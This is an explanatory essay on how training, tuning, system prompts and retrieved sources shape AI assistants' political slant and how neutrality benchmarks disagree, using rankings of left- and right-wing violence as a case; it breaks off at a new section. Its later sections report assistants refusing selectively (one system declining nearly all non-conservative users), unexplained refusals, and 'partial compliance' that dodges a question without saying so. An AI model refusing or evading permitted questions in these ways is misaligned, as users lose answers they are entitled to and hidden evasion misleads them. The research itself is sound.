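A developer can easily tell an assistant to vary which of two numbers it gives first, but most of the weight an assistant gives to different harms does not come from an instruction like that. It can come from the training text, preference tuning, the system prompt or retrieved sources. Outsiders can test the system prompt and the sources by changing them and asking the same question again. Training is harder to study because few people outside the companies can afford to retrain a large model. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, call current understanding of where political bias originates "limited".

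### Training text

The best evidence that training text can change how a model treats harms comes from small models. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng and colleagues further trained language models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the politics of the text. They then trained the models to recognise hate speech, without specifying which attacks were worse. Models with extra left-leaning text were generally better at recognising attacks on groups such as Black and LGBTQ people, while models with extra right-leaning text did better on attacks on white people and men.

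These models were far smaller than today's assistants, and developers train assistants on a mixture of text rather than on one side's writing. The experiment shows that text can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in Grok or ChatGPT.

Text also mixes what happens with what people think should happen. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe reported in 2017 that people's idea of a "normal" amount of something, such as daily television, tends to lie between the average and the ideal. Sarath Sivaprasad and colleagues found a similar mixture in language models (*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, 2025). In one experiment, they gave a model figures for the time people spent on an invented hobby, along with grades for how good each amount was. When the model had to pick an amount, its answers shifted from the average towards the amounts with good grades. They call the influence of the average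 descriptive and the influence of the ideal prescriptive.

An assistant answering from memory could distort facts in the same way. Suppose 10% of a movement's protests turn violent and most writers think none should. A model might give 7% as the typical figure, which would look like a count but partly reflect a view of how protesters ought to behave. The experiments don't show that this happens with political violence, and it is less likely when an assistant retrieves the real figure.

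### Preference tuning and facts about groups

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with responses to American opinion polls. Models that had not been tuned on human feedback gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The tuned models' answers were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The tuning may have passed on the views of the people who gave the feedback, but the models also differed in other ways.

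A newer comparison shows almost no difference between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, labelled "Base" and "IT" (usually short for instruction-tuned). Khetan and Khetan scored models' political values in role-plays, from −100 for the most conservative to 100 for the most liberal, and the two versions scored 25.7 and 26.1. A single pair is weak evidence, and scores for the same model varied widely from one scenario to another.

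Developers also tune models to treat social groups alike, which can conflict with accuracy about how groups differ. In *Fact-or-Fair* (2025), Jen-tse Huang and colleagues test factual accuracy and fairness separately, using 19 real statistics. The objective questions are about the statistics, such as which group has the higher unemployment rate. The subjective questions describe an individual, to test whether the model applies the statistic to that person. Huang and colleagues prove that a model can't score perfectly on both accuracy and fairness.

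The imaginary city from the discussion of crime rates shows why. Group A commits 25% of the violent offences there. A model that has to guess whether someone from Group A committed each offence will be right 75% of the time if it always guesses no, but only half the time if it guesses yes and no equally often. An assistant that doesn't have to guess can avoid most of this conflict by giving the rate when asked and declining to infer anything about an individual.

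In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues argue that treating groups alike is sometimes wrong. One of their examples is the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. Another is that calling Muslims "terrorists" may do more harm than calling girls "terrorists". The first example is a matter of law, but the second depends on a judgment about harm. Their benchmark of about 16,000 questions therefore separates descriptive tests, which have factual answers, from normative tests, which depend on values. In tests of ten models, they found that existing methods of reducing bias could make models worse at recognising relevant differences. A developer who tunes an assistant to treat groups alike may therefore unintentionally make it less accurate about crime rates.

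### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers can also study how a trained model chooses between harms without knowing which stage of training produced the pattern. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 to 23 models. They asked each model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options.

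From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a score for how strongly the model's answers favour it. The utility of an outcome x has an average μx and a variance σx², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If x's average is one unit higher than y's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

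To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes involving different numbers of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a·ln N + b

Suppose a is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Because ln 10 is about 2.3, one Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives. They report roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They also report a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life.

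These rates differ from the weights in a weighted sum, where every death counts the same. On the logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000, so each further life counts for less.

Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked directly, and argue that the forced choices uncover values that direct questions miss. The utilities stayed similar when they translated the questions, reworded them, relabelled the options or surrounded them with unrelated software logs. The order of the options did affect some answers. In close cases, GPT-4o often picked "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and count it as a 50–50 split, which improved the utilities' predictions of other choices.

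Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that the question format creates much of the result. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries, it favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that had one. In separate opinion surveys, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often changed models' responses by more than human responses typically differ between countries.

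GPT-4o's equal ratings on a five-point scale with a neutral option seriously challenge the claim that it places a fixed value on lives of each nationality. The scale is closer to ordinary use because an assistant answering a user can usually decline to choose. But the equal ratings don't prove that lives count equally in every answer, because a model can output a principle of equality and still favour one country in a task that doesn't mention it. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so their test doesn't show what would happen to the ten-to-one figure. If GPT-4o were only breaking ties, it should still choose ten lives over one, whatever their nationalities.

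Asking which "implied state of the world" is preferable could also lead a model to treat each option as news and judge what else the news suggests, instead of deciding whom to save.

Later work has repeated the method on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated seven models' utilities for religions, animals, countries and policies, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. However, it also reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) similarly found only limited agreement between the values that ten leading models endorsed and those they showed in decisions.

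Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's utilities depend on what it is writing. They had five models choose between 50 outcomes, first with no stated task and then while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of tasks, and rankings of human lives from different regions were among the least stable.

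The exchange rates moved further across the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of about 1.9. When the task was a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions for a video script and in none for the other settings.

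Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates as numbers of lives, but Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, which can change wildly when one utility is close to zero. Their results therefore can't directly correct the ten-to-one figure. They do show that asking a question without a task gives no neutral baseline, because answers in that setting differed from answers in the other settings more than most of those differed from one another.

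None of these experiments asked models to weigh deaths against arson, but the size of the shifts suggests when they could affect a ranking. In the CSIS counts for early 2025, the ranking reverses at the point where one death counts as much as two incidents. If a model's answers implied that a death was as bad as 20 incidents, dividing that rate by 2.47 would give about 8, and the political right would still rank as more violent. If the rate were 3, the same division would give about 1.2 and reverse the order. A user who asked for a school essay might then get a different ranking from one who asked for a Reddit post.

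Models from different companies may also weigh harms similarly. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suggest overlapping training text as the cause but did not test it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that models' values covered a narrower range than those of any human population it examined. Similar tuning could also make models' values alike. A user who compares two assistants' rankings of harms may therefore be getting a less independent second opinion than it seems.

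### The system prompt

In September 2025, the *New York Times* published a test of how xAI's instructions had changed Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC to Grok through its developer interface. They repeated the questions with the system prompts xAI had used at different times, which let them recreate earlier versions of the assistant.

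One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok replied that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". In June, Grok ranked the right as more violent in the public reply that Musk called false. With the 6 July prompt, Grok replied that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

Giving deaths a lower weight doesn't fully explain the July answer, because the right also leads the CSIS count of incidents since 2016. The answer could be correct only under a broader definition, such as one that counted individual acts during the riots of 2020. The new instructions don't seem to have included one. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they contained the line about media bias and another telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate. An earlier update had instructed Grok not to defer automatically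 to mainstream authorities, which might explain its demand for "neutral statistics" in May. Instructions about which sources to trust apparently changed the answer to a question about harm.

Grok's answer to another ranking question changed after Musk complained. When a user asked what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation", according to WBUR (2025). Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a concern Musk has often expressed. Counting could not show that either answer was correct, because someone would still have to compare the harm of false beliefs with the harm of fewer births, and decide what about Western civilisation is worth protecting.

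By 11 July, the edits had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third (roughly 14 of 41) had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage of the *Times* article that FlowingData quotes. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the answers also swung briefly to the left after Grok praised Hitler in early July and xAI changed the instructions. xAI reversed the shift days later.

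The *Times* took the leftward shift in Grok's answers as a sign that Musk's control over it was limited. Training may have given Grok views on abortion that a few lines about media bias couldn't change, but that would better explain why answers stayed the same than why they moved left. The instructions also asked for independence and scepticism, which don't imply conservative answers on every subject.

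The Decoder reported that Grok gave much more neutral answers to the same questions without xAI's public instructions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant. The evidence is weaker for any single answer, because a model's replies vary by chance and the published accounts quote only one for each version. Rerunning an old prompt also can't recover the posts and articles that Grok would have found at the time.

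Those posts sometimes included Musk's own. AFP reported that a later version, Grok 4, looked up what Musk had written before answering some contested questions, including which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. It did not do this in most of AFP's tests, but when it did, Musk's views could affect the answer without anyone writing them into the system prompt.

### Retrieved sources

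An assistant that searches before answering can also adopt its sources' choice of facts. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, tested this with 1,907 questions about American political news. For each question, they gave models one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They split the content into single facts and labelled a fact as biased, even if it was true, when only one article supported it and its selection could sway readers.

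The answers reproduced many of the biased facts. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, included between 55% and 60% of those from each side, compared with about 48% of the other facts. The two figures are averaged differently, but there is no sign in them that the model filtered out slanted material. Four models reproduced a larger share of biased facts from the right than from the centre, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but each difference was small enough to be chance. In several newer models, biased facts from the centre appeared most often.

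The labels depend on judgment. Five people labelled a sample of 594 facts and agreed only moderately, and an automatic system labelled the rest. Lai and colleagues also tested mostly small open models, with at most 72 billion parameters, so the leading assistants may do better.

Preference tuning reduced bias largely by making models leave out information. When Lai and colleagues tuned two models to favour less biased answers, the biased share of the facts in the models' answers fell from 7.9% to 2.6% in one and from 10.0% to 2.4% in the other. But the share of neutral facts that the answers covered also fell, from 45% to 23% and from 54% to 21% respectively.

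NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audited seven AI tools before the 2026 midterm elections. It based its questions on recent coverage by 12 partisan websites, six on each side, that present themselves as independent local news. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results. The tools cited at least one such site in 48.2% of 168 answers, 24 from each tool, and only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. The citation rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT.

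These figures don't show how often assistants cite such sites in ordinary election answers, because NewsGuard chose subjects that the sites had covered. A citation also doesn't prove that the site changed the answer, since most answers that cited such a site also cited other sources. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells reliability labels for news sources.

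The tools cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts suggest this may be because left-leaning sites publish far more often. If so, an assistant could give the left an advantage without any political preference in its training or instructions. A ranking of violence could be skewed in the same way if many more of the available pages described killings than arson.

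Developers have some control over this. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT's answers drew on a group of such sites covering key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. In an experiment with NewsGuard, NPR reported that chatbots handled foreign propaganda "surprisingly well" (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). But recognising a false claim is a different task from noticing that a set of true reports covers one kind of harm much more than another.

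## What tests of AI neutrality have found

Researchers need a standard of neutrality to test whether an assistant's answers are neutral, and they have chosen very different ones. Many early tests gave models political quizzes written for people and treated the middle of the scale as neutral. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes one such test of seven chatbots, in which only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. Quizzes are useful for spotting change over time, but nobody has shown that the midpoint of a quiz is neutral, and few users ask an assistant to fill one in. Newer tests mostly examine written answers.

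### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose that a neutral answer is one that both sides of an issue approve of equally, and as much as possible. Let s1 and s2 be the average approval scores that the two sides give an answer, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P, if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer, which they call the maximum equal approval response, is

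y* = the answer y in P with the smallest |s1(y) − s2(y)|

Both parts of the definition matter. A refusal might score equally with both sides, at 0.2 each, but it is not on the frontier if another answer scores 0.6 with both.

Stray and colleagues took 200 questions from Reddit, some calm and some angry, about 20 policy issues that divide Americans. Five models answered each question in their default way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about the trade-offs. There were 1,600 answers in total. The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

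| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Each side's approval of these answers was less than 10% below its approval of answers that took its own side, and on 60% of issues the balanced answer was the maximum equal approval response. Most default answers leaned liberal. Grok's were almost even on average, but they reached the frontier on only 5% of issues, so some other answer nearly always did better. Grok's average also combines answers that leaned in opposite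 directions, since liberals preferred its answers on abortion and conservatives preferred its answers on deportation.

These results are good evidence that people can approve of an answer that doesn't agree with them. But on some issues, approval fell much more when the answer was balanced instead of taking the participant's side. It fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues think these participants objected to any mention of the other side. One wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

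An answer can also win approval without being accurate. Suppose an accurate answer about political killings over the past decade scores 0.45 with conservatives and 0.80 with liberals, while a vague answer that blames both sides scores 0.65 with each. Both could be on the frontier, and the formula would then choose the vague one. Stray and colleagues expect readers to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research. They deliberately chose questions such as whether to tax carbon rather than whether the climate is changing.

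### Slant that readers perceive

Other researchers ask readers which political side an answer favours. In a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the second strongest in xAI's. They rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral.

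Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that in a later round, in late summer 2025, readers rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models shown, so Republican suspicion of AI can't fully explain the result.

Hall accepts that an accurate answer may seem slanted, and that some facts and principles should outweigh readers' impressions. But the answers to most of the study's questions depended on values. For example, a model from Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw its answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less slanted and better.

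An average slant near zero can hide opposing slants on individual topics. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, one version of Gemini had an average slant of only −0.02, but readers saw its answers as favouring Democrats on six topics and Republicans on three.

### Views and arguments included

A test can also count the views in an answer. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues developed the OvertonScore, named after the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. The score is the share of those views that an answer includes. If people hold five distinct views on an issue and an answer covers two, it scores 40%. Stray and colleagues report that the study had 1,208 participants. They object that the score rises whenever an answer adds a view, even if the answer becomes harder to read or one group's view puts off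 another group.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes that OvertonScore has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. One possible reason is that a model can seem neutral by being vague, which leaves most people's views out.

A related test measures which views a model will argue for when asked. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for left- or right-wing authoritarian positions, or for economically right-wing, socially liberal ones. Most did argue for left-wing liberal positions more extreme than their defaults.

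In June 2026, The Washington Post tested whether chatbots' answers to political questions contained arguments from one side or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the other 93%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

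This test rewards equal treatment of the two sides, so it can also reward false balance. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions on the tested topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. This objection is fair for those topics, but it doesn't explain why a model would argue only for higher taxes on the wealthy, since whether to raise them depends largely on values.

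### Distance from political parties

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) uses Sweden's eight parliamentary parties as another reference point. Before the September 2026 election, six models wrote essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts about 107 policy proposals. Each proposal was combined with 77 writing tasks and three wordings, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models.

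Another model classified each text, from 2 if it argued only for the proposal to −2 if it argued only against, with 0 for neutral or balanced texts. A model's position on an issue, b, was the average for the neutral wording. Voting guides supplied each party's position, p, on 97 of the issues, and the distance between a model and a party was

D = average of |b − p| over the 97 issues

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but none was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises the results by saying that most models ended up towards the middle of Swedish politics, with Grok as the exception. Grok was far more willing than the others to support requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, and it was the only one that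 leaned against a third legal gender.

The distances are weak evidence that models are in the middle. The voting guides placed parties only at −2, −1, 1 or 2, never at 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0, so it would be at least 1 away from every party on every issue. The distances also partly reflect how emphatic a party is. The balanced model's average distance would be 1 from a party that always answered mildly and 2 from one that always answered strongly, whichever sides the two parties took.

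The wording of the tasks may also have affected the results. Even the neutral version of a request could ask for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites agreement. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue under the neutral wording. Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking the classifications against human judgments.

### Company tests and expert rules

AI companies run their own tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that requested the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as essays supporting each party's healthcare policy. A Claude model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful and well argued. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97% and GPT-5 in 89%.

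OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, whose wording ranged from neutral to politically charged. A model checked the replies for five kinds of bias: giving personal political opinions, covering one side more than the other, dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political language, and refusing without good reason. By this measure, GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than earlier models.

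Both tests are easy to repeat, and paired prompts are a good check on fair procedure. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall mainly objects that the companies use their own models as judges, and that models' ratings of slant often differ from ordinary readers' ratings. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, give another reason for caution, since the models they tested often classified neutral articles as left-leaning and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

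NewsBench, a test from the company Forum AI, takes its rules from senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals. The rules depend on the type of question (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *NewsBench*). If a user asks for a one-sided essay, writing it counts as neutral. The model should correct a false premise without overcorrecting, and answer a question about what somebody should do by presenting the sides without steering. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) add in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that an answer can fail by treating weak and strong evidence as equivalent. This makes NewsBench less likely to reward false balance than a test that only checks for arguments on both sides.

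Experts applied the neutrality rules fairly consistently, with an agreement score of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much less about whether individual claims were true (0.39), mostly because they differed over how strictly to judge them. One disputed claim was that "most states" openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council. The full rules are secret, so outsiders can't check them. Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that a different panel might have set different standards.

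Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 leaned left more often than right when they failed the neutrality test, while Grok 4.3 leaned right. Claude's failures leaned left 12.7 times as often as right, and Gemini's 4.9 times. These published ratios can make the lean look larger than it is because they count only failures. Claude passed on 82.2% of questions and Gemini on 83.0%, so at most about 16% of Claude's answers and 14% of Gemini's leaned left.

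### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Standard | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | High and equal approval | Leaned liberal | Leaned liberal | Even, but below the frontier |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, first round | No slant that readers perceive | Most left-leaning | Close to neutral | Second most left-leaning |
| Washington Post | Arguments from both sides | 80% left only | 7% left only | 40% left only |
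| Bruinsma and colleagues | Distance from Swedish parties | Mostly balanced texts | Closest to the Social Democrats | As close to the centre-right Moderates as to the Social Democrats |
| Wilde and colleagues | Expert rules | 74.8% passed | 83.0% passed | 70.1% passed; failures leaned right |

Some of the differences between results come from updates to the models. But the last three tests all used Grok 4.3, which leaned left in the Washington Post test and right in NewsBench. The questions may explain this, since NewsBench includes loaded ones. A model can fail by accepting a right-wing user's false premise, even if it would argue against the death penalty when asked directly.

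Test results also depend on the reference point, since the same text could be centrist in one country and left-wing in another. The Washington Post's test counted support for a single-payer healthcare system as left-leaning, but tax-funded healthcare is ordinary policy in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American test, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the difference arises partly because Swedish politics is further left overall.

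Researchers also have to choose a reference point within a country. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compares each political side's share of mentions in answers with news audiences, opinion polls and the previous election result. For example, if 55% of mentions are of Democrats, the answers favour them by four percentage points compared with a 51% vote share, but disadvantage them by five compared with a 60% audience share for Democratic-leaning news outlets.

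Google's models did well on perceived slant, arguments from both sides and expert rules, so their good results depend less on the choice of standard. But several of the tests used developer interfaces, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that such results may not carry over to the chatbots people use. The *New York Times* test of Grok had already shown how much a company's system prompt can change the answers.

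### Few tests of ranking questions

Most of these tests ask about policy, such as whether to abolish the death penalty or adopt the euro. People can answer these questions by giving the case for each side. A ranking question such as "Has the left or the right been more violent?" also requires correct counts. A model could do well on policy questions and still get the counts wrong on a ranking question, or say "it depends" when one side is worse on every measure.

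NewsBench covers a wider range, with separate rules for factual questions and questions about what somebody should do. Ranking questions fall between the two.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative watchdog, tested a question close to a ranking question. It asked ChatGPT to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown, and then to explain. The watchdog called its prompt "entirely neutral". The wording favours neither party, but requiring a one-word answer first makes the model name a party before it can mention that responsibility depends on what one counts.

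### How chatbots labelled political killings

After Charlie Kirk's murder in September 2025, the conservative Washington Free Beacon asked chatbots about political violence, a test closer to the question users asked Grok. Its article *‘It Was a Fatal Right-Wing Terrorist Incident’* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all named Kirk's murder when asked for a recent assassination motivated by right-wing ideology.

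Some of the answers were factually wrong under any choice of weights. Gemini said that some researchers had identified Kirk's murder as the only fatal right-wing terrorist incident of the first half of 2025, but Kirk died in September. It had probably confused the case with the murder of Melissa Hortman, the only right-wing incident CSIS counted in that period. Perplexity also called Kirk's murder right-wing, although prosecutors had released messages in which the accused said he had had enough of Kirk's "hatred". Perplexity also put Hortman's murder in 2024 instead of 2025, but a wrong year is poor evidence of political bias. The Washington Free Beacon also got a year wrong, dating the Capitol riot to 2020.

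Perplexity also seems to have used different standards of evidence for the two sides. It declined to call the assassination attempts on Donald Trump left-wing because the authorities had not clearly classified them that way. That was reasonable, since the man who shot Trump in 2024 left no explanation. But it called Hortman's murder "indeed an example of right-wing violence", although the newspaper argues that the suspect's ideology was also unclear.

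Other complaints were about definitions and weights. Perplexity called the Capitol riot right-wing violence but described the violence at the 2020 protests as "part of a complex social context". CSIS makes a similar distinction by excluding most riots, a rule that people can reasonably reject. ChatGPT said that left-wing assassinations were "exceptionally rare". The newspaper replied with the CSIS finding that left-wing incidents had outnumbered right-wing ones in early 2025. Both statements can be true, because the first covers only killings of public figures and the second covers all attacks and plots, including arson.

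The newspaper found errors, but its examples can't show how common they were. It did not say how many times it asked each question, and Google said its engineers could not reproduce Gemini's original answer. Perplexity gave an accurate answer about Kirk after the newspaper contacted the company.

### What a test of ranking questions would need

A good test would include both questions that the facts settle and questions that they don't. The CSIS counts provide an example of each. The right was worse on both incidents and deaths over the past decade, while the order in early 2025 depends on how much weight each measure gets. The test would also need cases in which the left is worse on every measure. An assistant that always named a side or always said "it depends" would fail some of these questions.

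Researchers could separate how an assistant weighs harms from what it believes the facts are by giving it invented figures and then swapping the sides. Suppose the right has killed 10 people and set 40 fires, and the left has killed 4 people. The researchers raise the number of left-wing fires until the assistant calls the left more violent. If it switches at 160 fires, it is treating one death as equal to about 20 fires, because 10 × 20 + 40 equals 4 × 20 + 160. They then swap the labels. If the assistant now switches only at 220 fires, it is treating one death as equal to about 30 fires. Neither weight is wrong in itself, but the assistant would be weighing deaths differently depending on which side did the killing. Repeating the test many times, and for several writing tasks, would show whether the difference was more than chance.

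Tests that use invented figures can't show which facts an assistant would choose on its own. To find out, researchers would have to ask ordinary questions in the products people use, check every count, and record which measures each answer mentions and leaves out. They could adapt Lai and colleagues' method of comparing answers with news articles fact by fact.

People from both sides could then rate the answers, as in the approval studies, but a separate group should check the facts so that popular answers aren't mistaken for accurate ones. The researchers would still have to decide which weights are reasonable before marking "it depends" as right or wrong. They could publish the range they chose and show how widening or narrowing it changes the scores.

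## Ways an assistant can answer, compared on one question

An assistant with accurate counts still has to choose how to present them. Suppose a user asks whether the left or the right has been more violent in the United States since 2016. The sample answers below use CSIS figures that run to mid-2025, in which the right committed more attacks and caused more deaths. A real answer should also name its source.

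| Form | Sample answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | I don't take a position on which political side is more violent. | 12 |
| One verdict | The right has been more violent. | 6 |
| Figures only | Right-wing attacks and plots, 2016 to mid-2025: 152, with 112 deaths. Left-wing: 41, with 13 deaths. | 16 |
| What each measure implies | The right, if you count deaths (112 to 13 from 2016 to mid-2025) or attacks and plots (152 to 41). Possibly the left, if you count property damage and attribute the 2020 riots to it. | 35 |
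| Each side's case | Some people say the right, because its attackers have killed more people, including 23 in El Paso in 2019. Others say the left, because of the 2020 riots, the attacks on Tesla cars and the murder of Charlie Kirk. | 39 |
| Verdict under default weights | The right, by a factor of about eight, if each death counts as much as 20 attacks. | 17 |
| Ask the user | Do you mean deaths, injuries, the number of attacks or damage to property, and over what period? | 17 |

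All seven would fit easily into the 450 characters that Grok often stays under on X, so lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out the measure. They differ more in other ways:

| Form | Accuracy | Main omission | Use to a hurried reader | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Nothing to get wrong | The whole answer | None | Decline only when the facts hurt one side |
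| One verdict | True of deaths and attacks | The measure | High | Reverse it with a line in the system prompt |
| Figures only | Accurate | What the figures imply | Fair | Choose a favourable period or dataset |
| What each measure implies | Accurate | Injuries | Good, if the main result comes first | Add measures until the sides look even |
| Each side's case | True statements, misleading balance | How strong each case is | Poor | Give one side weak arguments |
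| Verdict under default weights | Accurate for that weight | Why the weight is 20 | High | Adjust the weight |
| Ask the user | Nothing to get wrong | The whole answer, until the user replies | Low | Name the measure that suits one's own side |

The question itself also leaves out jihadist attackers, who belong to neither side but killed 82 people in the same decade, according to CSIS figures that RSIS quotes. A comparison also doesn't show how rare these killings are. The Cato Institute attributes about 0.35% of US murders since 1975 to politically motivated attackers, even with the victims of 9/11 included.

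### Declining to answer

Declining avoids false statements, but readers may like it even less than a false answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 Americans rate 18 answers each from what looked like a working assistant. Some answers were correct and some were false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2. False answers scored higher, although participants rated them less accurate than the correct ones.

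Giving a reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction to 1.91 among people who saw two refusals. Among those who saw four, satisfaction rose only to 1.41, and the increase could have been due to chance. People also didn't rate the assistant's other answers as more accurate when it refused some questions, so they don't seem to have taken the refusals as a sign of care.

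Nahar and colleagues left out political questions, and people may be more willing to accept a refusal to answer a question about the left and the right than one about their health. Their result still supports the concern that preference tuning rewards a model for guessing.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people different responses to requests that might be harmful. Flat refusals got the worst reactions. "Partial compliance", which gives general information on the topic without the specifics and never mentions refusing, lowered people's opinions of the response less than half as much as flat refusals did. This approach is sensible when the specifics are dangerous. For a ranking question, the equivalent would be a paragraph about the history of political violence that never compares the two sides. Readers might prefer that to an open refusal partly because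 they don't notice that the assistant has avoided the question.

Refusals can also hide a slant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a system that took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but refused everyone else 97% of the time. When the researchers scored refusals as moderate answers, every system except GPT appeared balanced.

### Asking which harms the user means

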